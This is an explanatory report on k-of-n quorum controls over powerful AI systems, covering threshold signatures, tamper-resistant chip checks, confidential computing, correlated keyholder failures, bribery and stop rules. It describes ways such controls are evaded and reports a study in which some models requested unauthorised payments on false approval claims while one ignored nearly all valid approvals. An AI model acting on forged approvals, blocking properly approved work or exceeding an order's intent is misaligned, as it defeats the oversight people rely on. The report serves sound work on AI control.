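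A threshold signature looks like one person's signature, so it doesn't show which keyholders took part. An organisation that wants to hold keyholders to account for bad approvals needs to keep a separate record of who signed, or collect the required number of individual signatures instead.

FROST would also fail against a large quantum computer. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit schemes to NIST, the US standards institute. By October, NIST had preliminary descriptions of 60 schemes, including FROST and several designed to resist quantum computers, but was still waiting for the full technical submissions. Ordinary threshold signatures are ready to use, but anyone designing a quorum to last for decades has no settled standard to follow.

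### Chips that check the signatures

A signature requirement has no force unless a machine blocks actions that lack the required signatures. If ordinary software checks the signatures, its administrator can remove the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes moving the check into a small processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor would monitor what the chip computes, enforce rules on it, and accept new rules only if k of n parties had signed them.

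To accept a new rule, the processor computes a fingerprint of the proposed update and goes through the attached signatures. It skips any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted, and checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key. Once it has counted k valid signatures, it installs the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. An update that changes the list of signers or the threshold needs the strictest approval, because an attacker who could easily get one approved would use it to weaken the other protections.

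Operators might decline to install a rule they disliked. To prevent this, a chip could stop working unless it regularly received a licence specifying the oldest version of the rules it is allowed to run. Some proposals would give several states a say in issuing these licences.

How hard the check is to remove depends on where it runs. Firmware, the low-level code inside a device, is harder to replace than ordinary software because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. But a manufacturer that can sign new firmware alone can also remove the quorum rule, so a 3-of-5 rule may depend on a single company's key. If the check ran on a separate processor with a published design, outsiders could inspect that processor for back doors.

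Petrie and Aarne also distinguish enclosures that reveal tampering from enclosures that disable the chip when someone breaks in. Visible damage is enough to deter a company that fears being caught, but it would not stop a government that has decided to break the rules openly. Only enclosures that disable the chip offer much protection against a leader who is seizing power.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in checks would displace others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work on them. Parts could be added to existing chips sooner, but they would be easier to detach. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers several proposals under which a large training run could start only after every required party had signed. It finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the protection that cloud companies already sell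 and protection that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

### After the keyholders unlock the weights

Suppose three of five keyholders decrypt a model's weights for a week of safety tests. The engineers who run the computer holding the decrypted weights can then keep the model running after the week ends, give it other tasks, retrain it or copy the weights, all without further approval from the keyholders. For the quorum to control use as well as decryption, something has to check for its approval each time someone wants to use the model in a new way.

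Confidential computing is the most practical way to make a quorum rule binding in 2026. It keeps data and weights encrypted in memory and on the links between chips, with keys that the machine's operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware also produces attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. Keyholders could release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matched a program they had approved. That program could block export of the weights and require new signatures before it retrained the model or passed on a consequential order.

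Protection causes a modest slowdown. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. It slowed a well-configured model by about 1–3%, and training by 10–13%. Unadapted standard software lost 30–40% of its speed, mostly because of avoidable settings. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady slowdown on an older chip, but the larger of its two models reached full capacity with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

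Neither figure measures how well the protection works, because Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, assumed the security and measured only the overhead. Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and a manufacturer that could forge an attestation would have a power that the quorum rule doesn't mention. A flaw in the approved program would be just as exploitable inside the protected machine as outside it.

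A trial has shown that two organisations can share control in this way on a small scale. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the non-profit OpenMined put a model supplied by the AI company Anthropic and test questions from the UK's AI Safety Institute into one protected machine. The setup hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and the evaluation took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, which is small and public, so the trial tested the arrangement between the two parties but not whether it could resist a determined thief.

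Encrypted inference would remove the need to trust the machine, but it is much slower. One form, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model took 366 seconds to process an input of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. But this system hides only the user's input. The server holds the weights unencrypted, so its operator can do anything with them.

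Secure multi-party computation comes closer to what a quorum needs. Several parties each hold a share of the weights, much as Shamir's keyholders hold shares of a key, and compute the model's answer together without putting the shares in one place. Any party whose participation is required can block use of the model by declining to take part. Every word the model writes would then need enough parties to take part, as a threshold signature does. This is the most demanding version of proposals to split weights among countries.

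This method is still far too slow for large models. A survey of the field, *From Models to Services* (2026), reports that a three-party system needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. That system also assumed that all three parties would follow the protocol. Adding keyholders slows the process further. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that, in tests on very small networks, going from two parties to five raised the time per answer from under a second to several seconds, not counting any delay from sending data between them.

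As of 2026, cryptography alone can protect the unlocking of a large model, but it is not yet practical for controlling each use. For that, a quorum must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the program inside the protected machine.

### Tying an approval to one order

An approval has to apply only to one order at one time. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a signed record for cases where an AI agent has stopped and a person must decide whether it may continue. The signature covers both the system's evidence about the stop and the person's decision, so changing either invalidates the signature. The record carries a unique event number and expires after five minutes.

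Checking the event number proved essential. Without the check, the system accepted the same valid approval all 1,000 times Fernandez submitted it within the five minutes, allowing 999 acts that nobody had approved. With the check, it accepted the approval once. If the system didn't check the number, a single approval of an order such as "make one copy of the weights" could be reused to make a thousand copies.

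Fernandez also tested a k-of-n version with three signers, in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each. The system accepted every order in the three scenarios where enough people signed. It rejected every order in the other four, of which two had too few signatures, one included a forged signature, and one counted the same signer twice. These tests check the cryptography and the counting, but not the honesty of the signers. Repeating each scenario 1,000 times adds little, since a correct program gives the same answer each time. Fernandez explicitly leaves out the case of a stolen key or a corrupt keyholder, and notes that a malicious decision will pass the check if its author holds a valid key.

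Honest keyholders can also sign something they have misunderstood. Connolly and colleagues advise signers to examine each message, so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". To do this, signers need a trustworthy way to read the message. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signers' screens showed a harmless transaction while the signers approved a different one.

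With AI systems, it is also hard to write orders that are both exact and understandable to people. Keyholders can sign the fingerprint of a file of weights, which identifies the file exactly but doesn't show how the model will behave. They can also sign an instruction in plain English, such as "stop the intrusion into our network". Everyone can read that instruction, but an AI agent could follow it by disconnecting a server or by breaking into computers in another country. The signature would be equally valid in both cases, though the keyholders may have intended only the first.

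A narrower order reduces this risk. It could list the tools the agent may use, the machines it may touch and when its permission ends, and ordinary software could block anything outside those limits until the keyholders signed again. But whoever writes the limits must anticipate what the agent might try, and tighter limits lead to more requests. Keyholders will probably read fifty requests a day less carefully than one, and the work stops whenever too few of them are available. It therefore makes sense to require separate signatures only for acts that are rare and hard to reverse, such as copying weights or attacking a foreign network, and to let the agent do routine work under a general permission.

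### The model as a checker

Another option is to train the model itself to refuse orders that lack the required approvals. Every copy of the model would then have this check, including a stolen one, at least until someone retrained it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study published in October, tested how well language models handle such approvals. It used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every model was included in every experiment.

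The tasks were simulated office decisions, such as whether to pay a $100 expense. A hidden record determined whether the expense had been approved. The model saw only a claim that it had, sometimes with a description of who had signed. The researchers ran each task once with a true claim and once with a false one, and the model normally saw identical text in both cases, so it could not tell them apart. They recorded what the model requested separately from what the payment tool did. In the main test of enforcement, the tool had its own fixed program, or gate, which checked that the signatures were genuine and recent, came from enough different people, and covered that exact action.

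In one experiment, each model faced 240 false claims with invalid proof of approval.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the gate rejects every invalid proof. The other column shows how much the models differ. An organisation that relied on Llama or Nemotron to enforce its quorum would have let through about half of the unauthorised orders. Enforcement by a model is difficult partly because a model reading text cannot verify a signature. It can notice an old date or a wrong name, but a forged signature with a plausible description looks the same as a real one.

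Another experiment varied the approval rule and the number of corrupt signers. Under a two-of-three rule with no corrupt signers, nobody could produce a valid proof for a false claim, but Nemotron requested the action in 40% of such cases. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "the signer threshold bounds proof construction, not model obedience". Raising the threshold makes a false proof harder to obtain, but a model may still request the action without one.

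Claude had the opposite problem. Under the two-of-three rule, it requested the action in only 3.3% of false cases, even when two corrupt signers could supply a valid proof, but it also used valid approvals in just 0.8% of true cases. If a model ignores more than 99% of properly approved orders, the quorum is paralysed even when every keyholder has signed. The formula for paralysis omits this failure because it counts only missing and unwilling keyholders. The result comes from one model and one set of prompts, and clearer instructions might improve it, but anyone who uses a model as a checker should test that it accepts good orders as well as rejects bad ones.

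Signatures could also make the models more trusting without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. When a claim came with an authenticated statement that the signer had authority, Claude chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often if the claim was false, and the increase was about the same if it was true.

The gate counts signatures but cannot check whether the expense was real. In a test with Llama alone, false claims never got through when there were too few corrupt signers to meet the threshold, and always got through when there were enough. The researchers excluded Claude and Nemotron from this test because those models had behaved differently in a trial run, so the result shows how the gate works, not how models behave in general.

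A fixed program outside the model should count the approvals, and the model's own refusal should serve as an extra barrier, for instance against a properly signed order that is plainly illegal. The program must also control every route to the action. If an agent can pay the same bill through a web browser, a check on the payment tool will not stop it.

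## Why several keyholders can fail together

A program that counts approvals correctly will accept three genuine signatures even if all three signers obey the same boss. The odds of capture given so far assume that each keyholder comes under someone's control independently of the others. That assumption fails when there is a common cause, meaning one event or controller that captures several keyholders at once.

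### A floor that no threshold lowers

Suppose each of five keyholders still has a 5% chance of approving an order they should refuse, but a tenth of that risk, or 0.5%, comes from a common cause that makes all five approve it. Five approvals meet any threshold, so the chance of capture is at least 0.5%, more than four times the figure for a 3-of-5 quorum of independent keyholders. Separate failures bring the total for a 3-of-5 quorum to 0.59%.

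| Rule | Capture, independent keyholders | Capture, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.50% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.51% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 makes capture thousands of times less likely if the keyholders are independent, but only about 15% less likely with the common cause. The added risk of paralysis is just as large in both cases. Requiring a fourth approval lowers the chance of capture by 0.08 percentage points, while halving the probability of the common cause lowers it by 0.25 points and can be done without blocking any good orders.

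The one-tenth share is an assumption, but a much smaller share would still matter. If only a hundredth of each keyholder's risk were common to all of them, the floor would be 0.05%, which is higher than the chance of capturing an independent 4-of-7 quorum.

Shared causes of unavailability also set a minimum on the chance of paralysis. Suppose a tenth of each keyholder's 10% chance of being unavailable comes from something that stops everyone, such as a network failure. The chance of paralysis under a 3-of-5 rule then rises from 0.86% to 1.65%. No threshold can bring it below 1%, because even a 1-of-5 rule needs one person who can sign.

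### Shared employers and the power to appoint

Most shared causes of failure affect only some of the keyholders. Suppose two of the five work for the same company, anyone who controls the company controls both, and the company is as likely to be captured as any single keyholder. A 3-of-5 quorum then has the same chance of being captured as a 2-of-3 quorum, 0.73%. If three of the five work there, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single controller.

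Keyholders with different employers can still depend on one person for their posts. Anyone who can dismiss and replace k keyholders at will controls the quorum, because they can keep replacing people who refuse until k approve, without bribing or instructing anyone. If one candidate in five would approve a particular bad order, a leader would have to try fifteen people on average to find three who would. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order.

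Lesser powers over membership can have the same effect. Someone who can replace n − k + 1 keyholders in a k-of-n quorum can block any order. If the rule requires a majority of the members currently in office, dismissing every opponent works as well as replacing them. A leader who can add members to a 3-of-5 quorum needs to add three loyal ones to capture it if the threshold stays at three. If the threshold rises to a majority of the enlarged group, and all five original members are opposed, the leader needs to add six.

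The theft from Ronin in 2022 shows how a quorum can shrink to one organisation without anyone changing the rule. Ronin is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, which Sky Mavis built for its online game. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, which are servers that each hold a key. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran a fifth. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

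In March 2022, attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems after compromising one employee, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. That gave them the company's four signatures and, through the old permission, the fifth. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, together worth roughly $625 million according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw his money.

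If nine independent validators each had a 5% chance of being compromised, a 5-of-9 rule would fail about once in 30,000 cases. If one company holds four of the keys, the chance of failure rises to 1.1%, because an attacker who compromises the company needs only one of the other five keys. The forgotten permission raises the chance to at least 5%.

Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the network, and a low threshold kept them from stalling withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight of the nine, which would have stopped an attacker with five keys but lets any two lagging validators block withdrawals. It also began adding validators, and Ronin named their small number as the root cause. Who ran the validators seems to have mattered more, since under a majority threshold twenty-one validators would be little safer than nine if one company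 could sign for eleven.

### Shared software and information

Keyholders with no boss in common may still all rely on the same screen to see what they are approving. In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the signers saw a harmless transaction and approved a different one. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the exchange required at least three signers. The thieves took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether.

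The attackers did not break into Bybit's own systems, according to a forensic investigation reported by CTech. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the breach to a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside supplier of the signing platform. The attackers had tricked him earlier that month, and they used his access to alter the page on which customers reviewed transactions. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the Bybit signers used that page. A fourth or fifth signer relying on it would have seen the same false description.

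The signers had a second source of information in the small hardware devices that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without checking the full details there. They held separate keys but relied on the same information, so deceiving one supplier was enough to obtain every approval.

An AI quorum whose members all relied on one briefing would have the same weakness. Whoever wrote the briefing could falsely describe a training run as routine, or a copy of the weights as a backup, and honest, careful keyholders would still sign.

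### Buying approvals

Someone bribing a 3-of-5 quorum needs only three members, but bribing four or five can cost less in total when an opponent can respond with a counter-offer. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed this for legislatures.

A simplified version with five keyholders, three of whom must approve an order, shows why. Suppose an opponent will spend up to $30 million to stop the order, and the keyholders sell to whoever offers more. A buyer who bribes only three must pay each $30 million, or $90 million in total, because the opponent needs to win back just one. If the buyer bribes four, the opponent must win back two, so $15 million each is enough and the total is $60 million. If the buyer bribes all five, the opponent must win back three, so $10 million each is enough and the total falls to $50 million.

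A unanimous vote therefore doesn't show that no one was bribed. In this example, raising the threshold raises the cost of bribery to $75 million under 4-of-5 and $150 million under 5-of-5. The opponent matters just as much, because the bribes can be far smaller if the buyer arranges everything before anyone else hears of the order and can make a counter-offer. Announcing an order some time before the vote gives opponents a chance to act.

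In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest to buy. Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) that one of their propositions was wrong, and repaired it with an extra assumption. The five-keyholder arithmetic does not depend on that proposition.

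A buyer with no opponent may be able to capture a quorum for almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that this is possible if the buyer can pay more for decisive votes than for others. In an example from the earlier working paper (Dal Bó, 2004), a developer wants three neighbours to sell a green space that they would all much rather keep, and the decision is by majority vote. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green space if his vote is decisive.

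Each neighbour can see that if the other two vote the same way, his own vote changes nothing, so he gains a penny by voting yes. If they split, his yes decides the outcome, and he receives full compensation and the penny. Voting yes is better for him in every case. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote was decisive, and the developer owes three pennies.

The method works under every rule except unanimity. The table applies Dal Bó's results to five keyholders who would each lose the equivalent of $10 million if a bad order went through.

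| What the buyer promises to pay for | Rule | Cost of capture |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive approval, with a token sum for any other | 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 | Almost nothing |
| A decisive approval, with a token sum for any other | 5-of-5 | $50 million |
| Any approval, decisive or not | 3-of-5 | $30 million |
| The order going through, however each person voted | 3-of-5 | $30 million |

Requiring a fourth approval adds nothing to the price of this kind of bribe, but requiring all five makes every vote decisive. If one of the five is certain to refuse every bribe, a 4-of-5 rule also makes each of the other four votes decisive, and the price rises to $40 million. Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity after they have heard the offers. If any one member can force the switch, the buyer again has to compensate all five, but each member then has a veto, which brings back the paralysis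 that the lower threshold was meant to avoid. If all five must agree to switch, the buyer can prevent it by compensating only one of them.

For the scheme to work, the buyer must see how everyone voted and convince keyholders that a $10 million promise is genuine, although no court would enforce it. The keyholders must also care only about money and the outcome. Dal Bó assumes that buyers keep their word, which is most plausible for a corporation or state that expects to bribe many committees over the years. As indirect support, he cites American data in which interest groups gained about 10,000 times what they spent on political influence. Cheap bribes would explain that ratio, but so would many other things.

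In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) reach a similar result with a different model. The briber's best strategy is to offer small bribes openly to a large majority, and each member accepts because the proposal seems certain to pass anyway. They find that a demanding threshold combined with diverse members makes capture more expensive, while a larger committee makes it cheaper. In the binomial calculation, by contrast, adding independent members and raising the threshold in step made a quorum safer. Extra members help against attackers who compromise people one at a time, but they also make each vote matter less, which makes it cheaper to buy. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also find that voting in sequence lowers the price, which is a reason to collect approvals simultaneously.

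### Secret ballots and public records

If votes are secret, a buyer cannot tell who voted as agreed and can pay only according to the result. Secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whom to blame. Dal Bó compares these effects by assuming that each member suffers a personal penalty, such as losing office, when others see that he voted for something bad.

Suppose this cost is $2 million for each of the five keyholders, on top of the $10 million each would lose from the order itself. With public votes under 3-of-5, the buyer pays all five $2 million and promises each another $10 million only if their vote is decisive. No single vote is decisive when all five accept, so capture costs $10 million in total. With secret votes, Dal Bó assumes that the public dismisses every member after a bad decision. The buyer must then compensate three people for both losses, which costs $36 million, more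 than three times as much as with public votes.

If being seen to approve costs a keyholder $15 million or more, the price is the same under both systems. Public voting then has the advantage of removing only the guilty, so the committee becomes more honest over time.

This favours public records where outsiders can judge the orders and punish bad approvals severely. Many orders to a powerful AI system would involve secret military or technical details, and a badly informed public might punish the keyholder who was right. Secret votes are safer in that case, if they really are secret. A keyholder who can show the buyer a recording of their screen lets the buyer check the vote while everyone else still cannot. Threshold signatures hide the signers from outsiders, but not from the coordinator who gathers their contributions.

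### Threats and traded favours

A threat can take fewer resources than a bribe, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Dal Bó's model excludes threats, since he assumes that the buyer cannot take anything away from a voter. His case for unanimity therefore does not apply when a government can arrest all five keyholders, or when a criminal group can reach all their families. If five approvals are required, the attacker has to make five threats, but the last may be no harder to make than the first. Placing keyholders in different countries offers more protection, as long as fewer than k of them are within reach of any one government.

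Keyholders can also capture a quorum from inside by trading approvals. Suppose each of five organisations holds one key and wants its own exemption from a safeguard. Each exemption benefits the organisation that gets it by 10 points and harms each of the other four by 4 points. It does more harm than good, and judged on its merits it would lose four votes to one. But three organisations can approve one another's requests. Each then gains 10 points from its own exemption and loses 8 from its partners', for a net gain of 2. The two outsiders lose 12 each.

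The three can start trading approvals without anyone mentioning a deal, if one approves a colleague's doubtful request this month and expects the same next month. Raising the threshold to 4-of-5 would remove the incentive, because a trade would then need four partners, each of whom would gain 10 and lose 12. But if the harm falls on people outside the quorum instead of on the keyholders, all five can still gain by trading.

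Binding agreements between keyholders can prevent a buyer from capturing their decision or help them sell it for more. Dal Bó points out that committee members who could fine one another for accepting a buyer's offer could make their committee too expensive to capture, but they could also use the agreement to set a joint price and take most of what the decision was worth to the buyer.

### Whether the second approver checks

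Even with no bribe, threat or common boss, a second approval adds little if the second person relies on the first. Suppose one careful person misses 10% of bad orders. Two people who both check independently miss 1%. If the second checks only half the time and otherwise signs without checking, they miss 5.5%. If each relies on the other and checks only half the time, they miss 30%, three times as many as one careful person. Psychologists call such a drop in individual effort social loafing. In a related effect, diffusion of responsibility, people feel less personally responsible when others are there to act.

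*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person protects against too much trust in a machine. It compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with automated aids. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report, and as likely to follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training people about this bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems. Bybit's signers made much the same mistake when they trusted a display that another device could have contradicted.

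Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, so they offer real-world evidence on double-checking. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of those three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. In the studies that reported compliance, staff double-checked between 52% and 97% of the doses that required it. No study measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

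The hospital studies offer only weak evidence that double-checking works, but they aren't strong evidence that it fails. Few of them distinguished a nurse who works out the dose independently from one who hears the first nurse's answer and agrees, and the two checks may differ greatly in value. The studies also concern honest mistakes. A two-person rule forces a deliberate wrongdoer to recruit an accomplice or deceive the second person, and error rates on a ward don't measure that benefit.

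### Reducing the common causes

Independent appointment has the clearest arithmetic case. If no person or body can appoint or dismiss more than two members of a 3-of-5 quorum, an attacker must control at least two appointers to capture it. If two appointers control two seats each and a third controls one, any two of the three are enough, so the quorum is only as hard to capture as a 2-of-3 group. Five separate appointers restore the full protection of 3-of-5, unless something else connects them. The Ronin theft shows what can happen without such separation, but one case cannot show how much separation would help elsewhere.

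Separate information would have stopped the Bybit attack if at least one necessary signer had read the transaction on a system the supplier did not control and had refused to sign. For an AI system, two keyholders might have their own technical staff inspect the training code and computing records instead of reading the developer's summary. This takes money and time, and the medical studies do not show how much better an independent check is than a dependent one. Keeping information separate also requires keyholders to form a view before hearing their colleagues' views, although they can discuss the order afterwards.

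Rotation limits how long a secretly compromised keyholder can stay in place. If each keyholder has a 5% yearly risk of being compromised, and trustworthy newcomers replace everyone every two years, the chance of a 3-of-5 quorum being captured never exceeds 0.8%, compared with 32% after ten years without replacements. Rotation also gives keyholders less time to develop a habit of trading favours. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which changing the pairs of players significantly reduced both bribes and the bad decisions they caused.

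However, frequent rotation strengthens whoever makes the appointments. With two-year terms, a single appointer could fill all five seats within two years without dismissing anyone. If terms lasted five years and one seat opened each year, appointing a quorum would take three years. If the seats had separate appointers, no single appointer could choose a quorum.

A duty to record reasons makes it harder to sign without reading, and gives investigators something to compare with the facts. The underlying idea has some experimental support. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people relied less blindly on automated aids when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment did not test written reasons, however. Keyholders can also copy a colleague's reasons, so each should write their own before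 seeing anyone else's. Where bribery is a serious risk, the records could go under seal to an auditor or court, which could hold individual keyholders to account without showing a briber how they voted.

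## What happens when no quorum forms

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, could not read the result of its election. Members had voted for three directors and four officers through Helios, open-source software that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the tally. One trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part. According to IACR's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to work out the result or read individual votes.

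IACR scheduled a new election from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election*. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. IACR lowered the threshold to two of three for the rerun, as Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. That is hard to justify for an election of this kind. Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing the key and a 1% chance of being dishonest. Requiring all three makes collusion a one-in-a-million event, but about 3% of elections end without a result. Requiring two brings the chance of each failure to about 0.03%. Unanimity is then the better rule only if collusion is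 more than 99 times as bad as a lost election. The lost election cost IACR about a month, because the ballots stayed secret and the members could vote again.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, has planned for lost keys and absent keyholders in much more detail. It is responsible for the root signing key, which lets computers check that the answers to web address lookups are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part in activating the device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to the two companies that help run the system. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) describes 14 officers in all, a spare device at each site, and duplicates on the other side of the country.

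Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can restore it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share, and travel to a ceremony every five years to test or replace the card that holds it, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. A lost share should therefore be discovered within a year, while enough others remain to restore the key. IANA also keeps a pool of vetted replacements, and its *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve.

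With each officer unavailable 10% of the time, a 3-of-7 rule fails in only 0.018% of cases. The rule is also relatively easy to capture, since an attacker needs any three of the seven officers. ICANN can accept this risk because the officers' cards stay in safe deposit boxes and work only in a ceremony at a guarded site. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard, so the security comes from the boxes, the building and the witnesses rather than the PIN.

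### Starting and stopping

When the IACR could not form a quorum, no one could read its vote tally. Designers of an AI system have to decide beforehand whether a running system will keep running, stop, or fall back to limited use by default if no quorum forms.

The number of keyholders needed to keep a system running determines how many can stop it. If a system runs only while k of n keyholders keep renewing its permission, n − k + 1 of them can stop it by declining to renew. Any one keyholder can therefore stop it if all n must renew, but all n must decline if one renewal is enough. Similarly, if a system runs until s keyholders order it to stop, n − s + 1 of them can keep it running by not joining the order.

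Separate thresholds for starting and stopping a system can help when no quorum forms, but only if stops ordered by few people expire. If starting the system takes four of five approvals and stopping it takes one, a keyholder who can stop it again after every restart can prevent it from running unless all five agree. With expiring stops, one keyholder might be able to halt the system for 72 hours, two might extend the halt to a month, and a longer halt might require three. A lone objector would then have time to persuade the others but could not shut the system down permanently, as long as nobody could repeat the order on the same grounds.

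The formula for choosing a threshold by expected loss also works for stop orders, with false stops replacing capture and missed stops replacing paralysis. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of backing a stop that should not happen and a 10% chance of failing to back one that should. Requiring one approval is best only if a missed stop does more than about 450 times as much harm as a false one. Requiring two is best if a missed stop does between 2.6 and 450 times as much harm.

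That ratio varies widely between systems. A company that wrongly halts a training run loses some time but can resume from a saved copy. Wrongly halting the models that defend a hospital's network may expose patients to harm within minutes, and an attacker might trigger the halt for that reason before breaking in. So one keyholder might reasonably be allowed to pause a training run, while halting deployed systems should require two or three keyholders, or should leave a simpler system in charge.

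People can also use a false stop to harm others or to bargain with them. Anyone who can credibly threaten to switch off a system that others need can demand concessions without ever switching it off. This is the main problem with the schemes for AI chips.

### Rules that expire

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers an international agreement under which AI chips enforce a common set of rules. The agreement would use flexHEGs, the signature-checking processors described in the companion report. For example, a rule might block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

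In the basic scheme, every member of a small group of approvers must sign any change to the rules. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would build their public keys into the processor. Each set of rules includes an expiry period, perhaps three months, and a chip locks down when its rules expire. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

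If there are five approvers and a majority can extend the current rules, a single dissenter can block changes to the rules but cannot shut down the chips. Any three approvers can keep the current rules in force or shut everything down by refusing to extend them.

Expiry is meant to make chip owners install new rules and repair faults. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, because they are the most likely to contain bugs. Without expiry, states could promise to update and to report which version their chips were running. But one state could delay until the others had installed stricter rules, and would then be the only one still free to do what those rules forbid.

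#### Why every approver gets a veto

Unanimity prevents a group of states from using the rules for its own political ends, and the protection grows with the number and variety of approvers. It also makes the rules slow to change and lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide when to tighten them. Suppose one state would accept a new restriction once it put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, another at 5% and a third at 20%. If all three make the same estimates, the restriction has to wait until the estimate reaches 20%. Adding a fourth state could raise that threshold but not lower it.

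The veto works the other way when someone proposes to loosen the rules, because the most cautious approver can then block the change. Requiring unanimity therefore favours whatever rules the chips had at first. If those rules are loose, they will tend to stay loose while evidence of danger builds up.

In the unanimous scheme, smaller states could share a single seat as a bloc. The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, which requires only k of the n votes to approve. Some states might have more votes than others, and large companies might negotiate a vote of their own. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any vote that they cannot block alone. Without a veto, the other states could combine to slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or to force a leading state to share its technology. But a supermajority that can overrule one state could also stop that state from concentrating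 power. States might accept such a rule if none knew which would be overruled.

Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules by itself. The correct number is n − k + 1, the size of a blocking group. A state that negotiated for n − k votes, believing they gave it a veto, would be one vote short.

#### Hostages and secret extensions

If every approver also had to sign extensions, any one of them could demand concessions as the expiry date approached. The danger is greatest when a state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

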